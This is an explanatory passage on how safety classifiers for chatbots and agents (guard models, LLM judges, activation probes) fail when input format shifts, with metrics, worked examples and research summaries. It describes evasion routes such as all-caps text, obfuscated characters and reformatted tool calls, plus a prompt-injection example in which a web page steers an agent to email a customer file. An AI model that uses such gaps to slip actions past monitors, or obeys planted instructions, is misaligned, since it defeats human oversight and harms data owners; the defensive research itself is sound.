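# How safety classifiers degrade when the input format differs from their training format

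## What a safety classifier reads, and what counts as a change of format

A safety classifier is a model that reads text, or the internal state of another model, and outputs a verdict or a score for harm or policy violation. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents (language models that act through software tools) use these classifiers to check user messages, model replies, retrieved documents, agents' tool calls, and the outputs those tools return. When a classifier flags something, the system can block it, steer the model towards a refusal, or send the case to a person.

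Most safety classifiers are trained on short chat messages, but agents produce JSON objects, shell commands, and logs that run to thousands of words. A classifier that recognises a harmful act in one format may miss the same act in another, or may start to flag harmless text because of its punctuation. Measuring the effect of format takes care, because a new interface usually also brings new kinds of harm and changes the question the classifier has to answer.

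### Three kinds of classifier

A guard model is a language model that developers fine-tune for this one job. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known family in *Llama Guard*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that an in-house red team had labelled. Qwen (2025) trained the Qwen3Guard models on over 1.19 million samples and added a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe.

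Suppose a user asks a company's support assistant to email the full customer list to a private address. Software places this message inside a wrapper before passing it to a guard model. Llama Guard's wrapper contains the policy, an instruction on whose messages to judge, the conversation and the required output format. A tokenizer then splits the whole string into tokens, which are word fragments and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses this sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. Llama Guard's first output token should be "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score, and the system flags the message when the score passes a threshold.

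Format can affect every step of this chain. The model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, including braces, quotation marks, role names and the customer list, and it learns only through training which of them bear on harm. In Llama Guard 4, even the tags that mark off the policy and the conversation are ordinary text, according to Meta's documentation; special tokens delimit only the larger turns.

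An LLM judge works the same way without the fine-tuning. A developer writes a prompt that turns a general-purpose language model into a classifier. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) does this with two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, using the same classification template as for Llama Guard. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) appends the text to a fixed detection prompt and parses the reply, which yields a verdict but no score.

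An activation probe works differently. It is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the monitored model while that model processes the text. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, each of the n tokens has an activation vector x at one layer near the middle of the model, and the probe averages a weighted sum over the tokens:

f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n, with a flag when σ(f + b) > θ

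Here training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and θ is the threshold. One harmful sentence in a long document barely changes an average, so some newer probes use the highest-scoring token or window instead. A probe adds almost no computation because the model already produces the activations. Google has deployed probes for cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, which accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and calls an LLM judge only for scores in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

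Probes used to trail text classifiers in accuracy, but they no longer always do. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe of about 350,000 parameters that updates a harm score at every token. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in held-out agent traces, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. The probe had trained on over a million labelled passages of agent traces, so this result doesn't show how well it would perform on an unfamiliar format. A probe has no wrapper of its own, but the activations it reads depend on every token the monitored model has processed, including brackets and role labels.

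### One case, several renderings

*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model trained on several renderings of each case and provides useful terms for what can vary. It calls the underlying situation a "safety case" s and treats a classifier's input as x = Serialize(s, v), where v specifies the interface along six dimensions. The table below lists these dimensions, with a leak of customer data as the example.

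| Dimension | What can vary | In the data-leak case |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged | A user request, a reply, a whole dialogue, an agent's behaviour | The user's demand for the file, or the agent's act of sending it |
| Interaction structure | Single turn, dialogue, run of tool calls, several agents | One blunt message, or ten turns that lead up to it |
| Who acts | User, assistant, single agent, planner and executor | One agent sends the file, or a planner orders another to send it |
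| Context span | Prompt only, nearby turns, full record | The call alone, or the call with everything before it |
| Policy | Fixed list of harms, task-specific rule, user-defined rule | A general privacy rule, or this company's rule on exports |
| Written form | Plain text, chat transcript, JSON log, a framework's own trace format | The same call in JSON or as a shell command |

These dimensions do different things to the correct answer, and a definition has to keep them apart. Write q for the question, meaning whose conduct to judge and under which policy, and r for a rendering, so that the classifier g receives r(s). A change from r to another rendering r′ is a **format shift** when the case s and the question q both stay the same, and with them the correct label. A robust classifier then satisfies

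g(r(s)) = g(r′(s)) for every case s.

If q changes, the deployer has made a **task shift**. If s changes, the content is different, and a different verdict may be correct. A change in written form alone is a format shift, while a change in what is judged or in the policy is a task shift by definition. A change in any of the other three dimensions may or may not be a format shift. For example, a longer context span may add only padding, or it may add the line that shows the user had no permission. Robustness in this sense is also weaker than accuracy, because a classifier that passes everything satisfies the equation.

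Other researchers have set nearly the same requirement for other kinds of edits. She et al. require a verdict to stay the same when benign retrieved documents are added to the user's query. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, require every paraphrase of a reply to get the same label as the original. In their example of a failure, one guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41. Both edits differ from a format shift in the strict sense, which changes the container but keeps the names, values and recipients. A paraphrase keeps the container and changes the words, while added documents leave the original text unchanged but surround it with more text.

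The hard part of all such tests is knowing that the correct label has not changed. Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model write the paraphrases and then used the same model to discard those that changed the meaning, so some of the flips they count may come from altered meanings that the model missed. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, restyled model replies as bullet points, news reports and stories, and had people relabel them without seeing the old labels; agreement was at least 99% for each style. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) has the strictest control. Its code rewrites an agent's JSON tool call as a Python call or a shell command, parses the result back, and accepts it only if the tool and every argument match the original exactly. All 6,764 calls that the code could render passed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran placebo edits, such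 as adding one trailing space, and counted only the flips in excess of those seen with the placebo, because some hosted models change their verdicts even when the input has not meaningfully changed.

### When the question changes too

Task shift is easily confused with format shift because both often come with a new interface. Inan and colleagues designed Llama Guard with separate instructions for two tasks, judging a user's prompt and judging a model's response, and the same conversation can get a different label on each. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the model recommends stealing one from a zoo, which is unsafe.

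A change of policy can change a classifier's verdict on the same text. Qwen reports results for Qwen3Guard in a strict mode, which counts "controversial" cases as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. For the 8-billion-parameter model, switching from strict to loose, with no change in format, raises the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on unsafe cases, defined below) from 68.9 to 82.8 on the ToxicChat benchmark and lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis. Each benchmark's labels follow some policy, so a classifier may score badly on a new benchmark only because it applies a different one.

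Changing an example's format can easily change its content too, as the training data from Pham and colleagues shows. One of their published examples starts from a harmless reply about giving a good presentation at work. In the agent trace that a language model generated from it, the user wants old presentation files removed and the agent deletes all of them, so the trace is labeled "unsafe". Pham and colleagues prompted the model to write new cases rather than copy the source. That may be sensible for training, but different verdicts on the reply and the trace are not an error and should not count as a flip.

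### A data leak in four forms

Take a company whose policy forbids sending customer records outside, and a user with no permission to export them. The request and what follows from it might look like this:

```
Chat message:   Email customers.csv to j.doe@mail.example
JSON tool call: {"tool": "send_email", "arguments":
                 {"to": "j.doe@mail.example", "attachment": "customers.csv"}}
Shell command:  send_email --to j.doe@mail.example --attachment customers.csv
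Agent log line: 14:02 send_email to=j.doe@mail.example
                attachment=customers.csv status=sent
```

Going from JSON to shell changes only the format. The tool, recipient and file are identical, the classifier must still decide whether the action should run, and a program can convert either string into the other. If the classifier also receives the same request and history both times, any change in its verdict is a classifier error.

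The step from the chat message to the tool call is usually a task shift, even though both are unsafe here, because a classifier on user input judges what the person wants, while a classifier on tool calls judges what the agent is about to do. Alfano and colleagues label each passage of a trace separately because a harmful request can draw a harmless reply, as when the agent refuses. A safe request can also lead to an unsafe call. For example, the user may want only a summary of a web page, but a hidden instruction on that page may direct the agent to send the file to a given address. The chat message and the JSON call would count as renderings of one case only if the deployer kept the classifier's question the same, for instance by having it judge whether carrying out each text would leak customer data.

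The log line keeps the same label only conditionally, because it records that the email went out, which the tool call did not. If the line contained "status=blocked" instead, a monitor that detects completed leaks should give a different label, but one that detects attempts should not. If the line sits among five hundred others and the classifier has to judge the whole record, the deployer has changed both the context span and the target of judgment.

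None of the four strings shows, on its own, that the address is outside the company or that the user lacks permission. That evidence is in the system's instructions or the earlier turns, so a test that drops it has removed content. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that in the AgentDojo steps the sign of harm is an injected instruction in the history before the call, whereas in AgentHarm the request is malicious and the call itself is the harm. A policy change could also make all four strings safe without an edit, for example if the company permits exports to a contracted auditor and this address is the auditor's.

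### Counting errors and counting flips

A paired test runs a classifier on the same labelled cases in two formats and compares its verdicts case by case. The invented counts below are for 200 tool calls, each written once as JSON and once as a shell command. Half of the calls are unsafe.

| Verdict | Unsafe calls | Safe calls |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in both formats | 74 | 2 |
| Flagged only as JSON | 6 | 8 |
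| Flagged only as shell | 16 | 18 |
| Flagged in neither | 4 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the classifier flags. In JSON, it flags 74 + 6 = 80 out of 100, so recall is 80% and the miss rate is 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, which in JSON is 2 + 8 = 10 out of 100, or 10%. These two rates make up the operating point, which moves to 90% recall and 20% false positives in the shell form.

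Precision is the share of flags that are correct. In JSON it is 80 of 90, or 88.9%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 84.2% for JSON and 85.7% for shell. Shell scores slightly better on F1 even though it doubles the number of harmless actions the system would block. F1 also depends on how common unsafe cases are. If only 1% of calls were unsafe, the same JSON operating point would give a precision of about 7% and an F1 of about 14%. A different mix of cases can therefore be enough to lower F1 from one benchmark to another.

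Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 170 out of 200 in both formats, or 85%. Yet 6 + 8 + 16 + 18 = 48 verdicts changed, a flip rate of 24%. She and colleagues call a flip negative when a correct verdict becomes wrong and positive when a wrong one becomes right. Accuracy is unchanged here because there are 24 of each. The flip rate is easy to measure on live traffic because it needs no labels, but telling the harmful flips from the helpful ones does require labels.

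Accuracy figures can hide many flipped verdicts between formats unless accuracy is very high in both. With two possible verdicts, a flip means that exactly one of the pair is wrong, so the flip rate cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves this bound for two models on the same inputs, and the same arithmetic applies to one model on two formats. If the model is 85% accurate in both formats, up to 30% of its verdicts can flip. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) give the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%, whose verdicts may differ on anywhere from 1% to 19% of inputs.

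Real classifiers do behave this way. In the restyling experiment by Eiras and colleagues, which used 50 unsafe and 50 safe replies, the guard model WildGuard's accuracy fell from 93% on the originals to 91% on the story versions, a difference small enough to be noise. At least eight verdicts changed, however. Misses rose from 1 to 6 and false alarms fell from 6 to 3, so the most common error changed from blocking a harmless reply to passing a harmful one. The example shows that verdicts can change while accuracy barely moves, but it is weak evidence about the effect of format, because the sample is small and the restyling altered wording as well as layout.

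Two further measures need scores, not just verdicts. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose two unsafe calls score 0.9 and 0.6, and two safe ones score 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four unsafe–safe pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. If a new format lowers every score by 0.15, the ranking and the AUC don't change. But at a threshold of 0.5, the second unsafe call falls from 0.6 to 0.45 and is missed, so recall drops from 100% to 50%. Lowering the threshold would restore the recall. If the AUC falls, the classifier separates the cases less well overall, and moving the threshold can only trade misses against false alarms.

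Expected calibration error measures how far a classifier's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. An evaluator sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If 100 verdicts have a confidence of 0.9 and 70 are correct, and another 100 have a confidence of 0.6 and 60 are correct, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the error is 0.1, or 10 points. This error matters to deployers who let the system act on confident verdicts and send doubtful ones to a reviewer. Pham and colleagues found that every public guard model they tested had an error above 30 points on at least one of three benchmarks outside ordinary chat moderation, although those benchmarks change policy and content as well as format. They could not calculate the error for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2 because those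 models' interfaces did not return token probabilities.

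## How classifiers come to treat format as evidence of harm

Developers of safety classifiers usually take harmful examples from one source and safe examples from another. For example, the harmful texts might come from a public collection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and the safe ones from office emails. The two groups then differ in length, greeting, punctuation and layout as well as in harm, and each of these differences predicts the label. A classifier that relies on the format differences has learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to whether a text is harmful.

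### How training rewards a shortcut

Take an invented training set of 1,000 harmful chat prompts and 1,000 harmless emails. Every email starts with "Subject:" and no prompt does. A simple classifier has two inputs. The first, h, is 1 when the text seems to ask for something harmful, and it is right 90% of the time. The second, φ, is 1 when the text starts with "Subject:". The classifier computes

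score = σ(a·h + c·φ + b)

and training adjusts a, b and c to reduce the error on the 2,000 examples. A classifier that used h alone would make 200 mistakes, while one that used φ alone would make none. Training therefore gives φ a large weight and has little left to gain from h. Suppose it ends with a = 2, c = −8 and b = 3, and the system flags scores above 0.5.

| Text | h | φ | Score | Present in training? |
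|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat prompt | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Harmless email | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Harmful email | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | No |
| Harmless chat prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | No |

The classifier passes the harmful email and flags the harmless chat prompt. It would still be 100% accurate on new examples from the same two collections, because on those examples φ gives the right answer even when h is wrong.

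*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) makes the general point that if attack examples share a surface feature, such as a position in the prompt, certain tokens or a topic, a model can minimise its training loss by relying on that feature instead of on malicious intent. Layout is likely to be one of these features because it tends to be uniform within a dataset and is very easy to recognise.

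### Taking the harm out and keeping the form

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what activation probes on three language models rely on by removing the harm from prompts and keeping their form. They trained each probe on one benign and one malicious dataset, and each classified at least 98.6% of the original malicious prompts correctly. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words with harmless ones and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions as malicious.

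When GPT-4o rewrote harmless prompts from two of the datasets in a different sentence pattern, the share of correct verdicts rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. Some of the swapped prompts may have kept a trace of the original request, which would inflate the number of false alarms before the rewrite, but this is very unlikely to explain so large an increase. The shortcut here was phrasing, which is closely related to format but not the same.

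When Wang and colleagues asked the language models themselves whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. A word-counting classifier that used no language model also scored above 95% accuracy on most of the standard tests, so a probe could pass those tests without detecting harmfulness.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports a crude shortcut in probes that screen tool outputs for prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent will process so that the agent obeys it. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation. Ordinary probes flagged 41% to 80% of conversations without an injection, and 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like an injection.

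Kale and Vishwanath then added harmless cases of both kinds to the training data and changed nothing else. In applications the probes had trained on, false alarms fell to 4–27% and 3–16%. This is good evidence that the shortcut came from the training examples rather than the probe's design. Guard models also learn shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) documents that they rely on refusal phrases.

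### From social media to chat

When chatbots became popular, most toxicity classifiers had been trained on social media, where people state their views. Chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic message may look like an ordinary request. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that people had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. About 7% were toxic. At the recommended settings, OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7% of the toxic messages and the Perspective API caught 2.7%.

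Lin and colleagues tested the role of training data by training the same small language model, RoBERTa, on different datasets. It reached 37.2% recall on ToxicChat messages after training on a mix of six older toxicity datasets, and 68.7% after training on other ToxicChat messages. The gap comes from the training data, but the datasets differed in topic and in their definition of toxicity as well as in format.

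Some of the recall was lost because the recommended threshold for Perspective, 0.7, was too high for chat messages. In a trial sample, a threshold of about 0.04 would have missed only 1 of 48 toxic messages, although it would have left roughly 40% of all traffic for people to check. Perspective's scores still carried information about toxicity in chat messages, but they had shifted downward.

### Holding out a whole dataset

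*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much ordinary testing misses. The study combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The safe texts include Enron office emails and several sets of everyday instructions. For the main tests, Fomin merged two password datasets, which left 17 datasets: six entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed.

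The classifiers are activation probes. Each is a logistic regression on the activations at one layer of a language model, taken at the last token of the user's message. Fomin tested them in two ways:

- **Five-fold cross-validation** shuffles all the texts together and splits them into five parts. A probe trains on four parts and classifies the fifth, so it has usually met other texts from every dataset in the test.
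- **Leave-one-dataset-out testing** trains a probe on every dataset except one and tests it on the one left out, then repeats this for each dataset. The probe has no examples of the test dataset's layout, style or content.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. This means that when a malicious text was paired with a benign one, the malicious text failed to score higher about 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and about 9% of the time on held-out datasets. The gap in AUC was 8.4 points for Llama, 8.0 for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. Official test sets did not reveal the gap, with an AUC of 0.997, because they come from the same datasets as the training texts.

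The Enron results may be an example of a format shortcut. When the probe was trained on other Enron emails, it cleared 99.2% of those in the official test set. When Fomin held Enron out of training, the probe cleared 82.6% of a different sample, wrongly flagging more than one in six ordinary emails. The main email datasets left in training were LLMail, which is entirely malicious, and BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. A probe trained on them could easily learn to treat email layout as a sign of attack, although Enron's unfamiliar business content may also have contributed to the errors.

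Results for other datasets varied widely. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on jayavibhav, a mixed set of injections, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on safeguard, another mixed set. Results also depended on the underlying language model. On InjecAgent, where the attack arrives in a tool's response, the held-out probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

Datasets that are all malicious or all benign let a classifier infer the label by recognising the dataset, but they cause only part of the problem. On five datasets that mix malicious and benign examples, the average accuracy gap between cross-validation and held-out testing was still 12.5 points.

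### Finding the shortcut features

Dataset shortcuts can exist only if the activations reveal which dataset a text came from. Fomin showed that they do by training a separate classifier to name the source dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time from Llama's final-layer activations, where guessing would give about 6%. It reached 96.6% on the output of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a long list of features, most of them zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

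These features also let Fomin look for individual shortcuts. Let w be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's coefficient retention is the smallest ratio of the two:

r = min over i of (w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w)

Suppose a classifier is trained on three datasets, and its feature for "Subject:" lines has a weight of 2.0. Leaving out each dataset in turn changes the weight to 1.9, 2.1 and 0.2. Dividing these by the full weight gives 0.95, 1.05 and 0.10. The smallest ratio, r, is 0.10, so nearly all of the feature's weight depends on the third dataset. A second feature responds to orders to ignore earlier instructions. Its weight is 1.5 with all three datasets and 1.4, 1.5 and 1.2 when each is left out in turn, so r is 0.80 and the feature is fairly stable.

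Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it ranges from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious texts as on benign ones, so simply checking whether a feature is more common in malicious texts would not have caught them.

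However, removing the identified shortcuts barely changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying much the same information, and does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B. The table gives the change in overall accuracy on held-out datasets.

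| Fix | What it does | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Penalises representations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Reweighting by size | Gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Milder reweighting | Weights texts by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
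| Category reweighting | Balances the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and benign texts | 0.0 |
| Shortcut removal (Gemma) | Sets 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The most informative failure was subspace projection, which deletes the directions that identify a dataset and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the loss came from the particular directions removed. The effect varied greatly between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so deleting them also removes information used to detect attacks. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, and the result for adversarial training was unstable from run to run, so better versions may exist.

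Outsiders can rarely check a published classifier for such shortcuts because they don't know what data it was trained on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluated a range of injection detectors, and only two came with enough information about their training data to audit.

### Guards and judges on different attack channels

Fomin compared the probe with three classifiers that receive only text. PromptGuard 2 is Meta's small detector of injections and jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 is a later version of the guard model that Inan and colleagues introduced. The LLM judge is Llama-3.1-8B with a short instruction to answer safe or unsafe. The figures are recall in percent, except in the last row. The probe's threshold here is 0.9, and its results on each dataset come from a version trained without that dataset.

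| Attack type | PromptGuard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | LLM judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 36.7 | 97.4 | 85.8 | 64.7 |
| Jailbreak | 48.5 | 28.9 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Injection in outside data | 37.3 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 53.1 |
| Injection in a tool response | – | – | 21.5 | 91.5 |
| Password extraction | 100.0 | 15.2 | 31.8 | 68.7 |
| Mixed datasets | 54.5 | 38.8 | 73.8 | 74.9 |
| False-positive rate | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

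Llama Guard's recall drops from 97.4% on plain requests to 27.4% on injections in outside data such as emails. This drop can't be attributed to format alone, because Llama Guard's policy covers harmful content, and an instruction to forward somebody's search history may not fall under any of its categories. PromptGuard 2 specializes in injections and misses most plain harmful requests. The two blank results are due to format, because neither guard's input can represent the tool definitions that the agent cases need.

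The probe had a further advantage because it had trained on other datasets with similar attacks. At a stricter threshold, set to match PromptGuard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probe caught only 20.5% of injections in outside data, fewer than PromptGuard 2 did.

Fomin tested an LLM judge with four prompts on the same 10,054 texts, and the results varied a lot with the wording. With the basic prompt, the judge caught 11.0% of indirect injections (those that reach the model through outside data) and flagged 1.4% of safe texts. With a prompt that named indirect injection as a threat, it caught 23.5% and flagged 0.5% of safe texts. With a prompt that included three worked examples, it caught 46.0% and flagged 3.5%.

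In the fourth prompt, Fomin told the model to act as a security analyst. It caught 93.0% of the injections but flagged 18.9% of the safe texts, including 91.1% of BIPIA's benign emails. Since it labeled nearly every email "unsafe", with or without an attack, it was close to judging the kind of document. Fomin also tried a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, but on the attack texts the judge's output always broke off before a verdict.

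### How much of the loss is due to format

Leave-one-dataset-out testing changes layout, wording, topic and attack method at once, so Fomin's gap is an upper limit on what format could explain in those datasets, not an estimate of its effect. Content clearly matters, since AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mainly of direct harmful requests, yet the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out. When Fomin held out both together, accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

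Shifted thresholds also account for some of the loss. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA to 0.73 for jayavibhav, and using the default of 0.5 on BIPIA lowered F1 by 17 points. Score shifts can also affect the AUC of 0.912, because it is calculated across scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUC can fall even when each probe ranks its own texts well.

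A large drop in a classifier's score can have little to do with format. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested an injection detector from the company ProtectAI, a DeBERTa model with 184 million parameters. Its F1 was 0.721 on a mix of nine jailbreak datasets but 0.004 on a test set built from five of them. Those five contain mostly plain harmful requests, which an injection detector isn't necessarily meant to flag. Fomin similarly found that a ProtectAI detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but 0% of plain harmful requests. The drop is therefore probably due mostly to a change in task. F1 is also misleading on this test set, which is 97% malicious, because a classifier that flagged everything would score 0.985.

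The classifiers that Majhi and colleagues trained themselves give a fairer picture of source shift. A support vector machine that uses word frequencies had an F1 of 0.964 when trained and tested on all nine datasets. When trained on four and tested on the other five, it had an F1 of 0.424 and a recall of 27%. Another word-based classifier passed 72% of the attacks with too much confidence for a cascade to send them to a stronger model. Here too, the new datasets differed in their requests as well as their style.

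Few studies separate these factors. According to *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), no earlier work on injection detectors had controlled both the instruction's position and the typical injection vocabulary while keeping whole attack types out of training.

### Capital letters and disguised characters

Changing only the characters of a prompt gives a much cleaner test. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained eight versions of a 400-million-parameter classifier on 29,095 prompts from the Aegis 2.0 safety dataset. They then put the test prompts in all capitals. This leaves the request unchanged (in a hand check of ten prompts, all ten kept their label), but the tokenizer splits capitalised words into different tokens.

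Capitals lowered every version's balanced accuracy, by between 8 and 23 points. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the recall on unsafe prompts and the recall on safe ones, so guessing gives 50%. The largest drop was from 80.8% to 57.6%. The two versions that had learned to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict lost the least, about 8 points each. These averages don't show whether capitals led mainly to misses or to false alarms, and Alderete and colleagues did not report the same test for the larger prompted model in their study. They also varied spaces and quotation marks, but for those tests they reported how the versions compared with one another, not how much accuracy each one lost.

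Majhi and colleagues altered both safe and malicious prompts more severely, using a program that replaced some letters with digits or symbols, misspelled some words and inserted invisible characters. They tested two classifiers trained on the same unaltered prompts, one built on DeBERTa and one on Google's Gemma-2-2B. The F1 of both fell from above 0.96 to just under 0.69, but for opposite reasons. Gemma's recall dropped from 97% to 56%, while its false-positive rate, calculated from the published precision and recall, rose only to about 7%. DeBERTa still caught 86% of the malicious prompts, but it flagged about 76% of the safe ones, up from 3%.

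## The instructions and slots wrapped around the text

The wrapper around the text is part of the input to a guard model or an LLM judge, so a deployer can change the verdict by changing only the wrapper. A guard model's developers train it with one particular wrapper.

The wrapper also contains the question the classifier has to answer, so changing the wrapper can change the task. Rewording a policy without changing what it forbids is a format shift, but adding a category or asking the classifier about a different message is a task shift.

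### The parts of a Llama Guard wrapper

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full wrapper for Llama Guard 3. The wrapper has five parts, shown here with the data leak from the first section.

| Part | What Llama Guard 3 receives | In the data-leak case |
|---|---|---|
| Task line | A request to check for unsafe content in either "User" or "Agent" messages | "User" to judge the request for the file, "Agent" to judge the reply |
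| Policy | Categories S1 to S13, by name alone or with descriptions | S7, Privacy, is the closest |
| Conversation | The messages, each labelled as the user's or the agent's | The request, and the reply if there is one |
| Turn instruction | An order to assess only the last message from the chosen role | Earlier messages serve as context |
| Output format | "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line, violated categories on the second | "unsafe", then "S7" |

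The task line and the conversation have to match. A developer must leave out the agent's reply when the classifier is judging the user's message, but include both messages when it is judging the reply, because the request gives the reply its context. Software that always sends the whole exchange therefore uses the wrong format for every check on user input.

Developers can edit the policy. The default description of S7 covers sensitive personal information about private individuals, so it may not cover a list of corporate customers. A developer could write a description that covers such a list, but Meta trained the model on its own categories, and the model may follow new text less reliably.

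Other guards have wrappers that look almost the same as Llama Guard 3's. The wrapper in Meta's *Llama Guard 2* documentation uses nearly identical sentences but lists 11 categories, with Privacy as S6 and Intellectual Property as S7. The special tokens around the text also differ, and Meta changed them again for Llama Guard 4. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* page shows a similar task line, but the model must rate both the user's message and the reply, and its S1 and S2 are Violence and Sexual. If software looks up Llama Guard 3's "S7" in the Llama Guard 2 list, it will correctly block a data leak but record it as a copyright problem.

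### Fixed wrappers and supplied policies

WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a fixed wrapper into which the deployer inserts a user request and, optionally, the reply. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *WildGuard*, the model then predicts in one pass whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful.

With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, the deployer writes the policy, and the model reasons from it before labelling the text. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test with several policies in the prompt at once, in which a text counted as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under every policy. The larger model, with 120 billion parameters, got 46.3% of texts right, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 90% of the time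 on each of eight independent policies would score only 43%.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from combining rules. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards that take their policy from the prompt, tested the same models with the whole policy and with one rule at a time. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's average score rose from 23.6% with the whole policy to 52.4% with single rules, and the smaller one's rose from 22.5% to 44.5%. A deployer can therefore gain accuracy by splitting a policy into separate questions, but this requires more calls to the model.

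If a policy is stable, a guard that accepts new policies isn't necessarily the most accurate choice. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

Many guards can't sort prompts into risk categories that the user defines. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, covers 18 guards, and only four could do this. Newer guards may be more flexible. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one with a default list of more than 80 risk types, which an operator can narrow, expand or replace with new rules for each use.

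### Missing wrappers and doubled markup

Most guards are fine-tuned chat models, so if a developer sends one only the text, without the wrapper that asks it to classify that text, it may simply reply to the message. A wrapper borrowed from another guard does ask for a classification, but it uses unfamiliar category names and a different output format.

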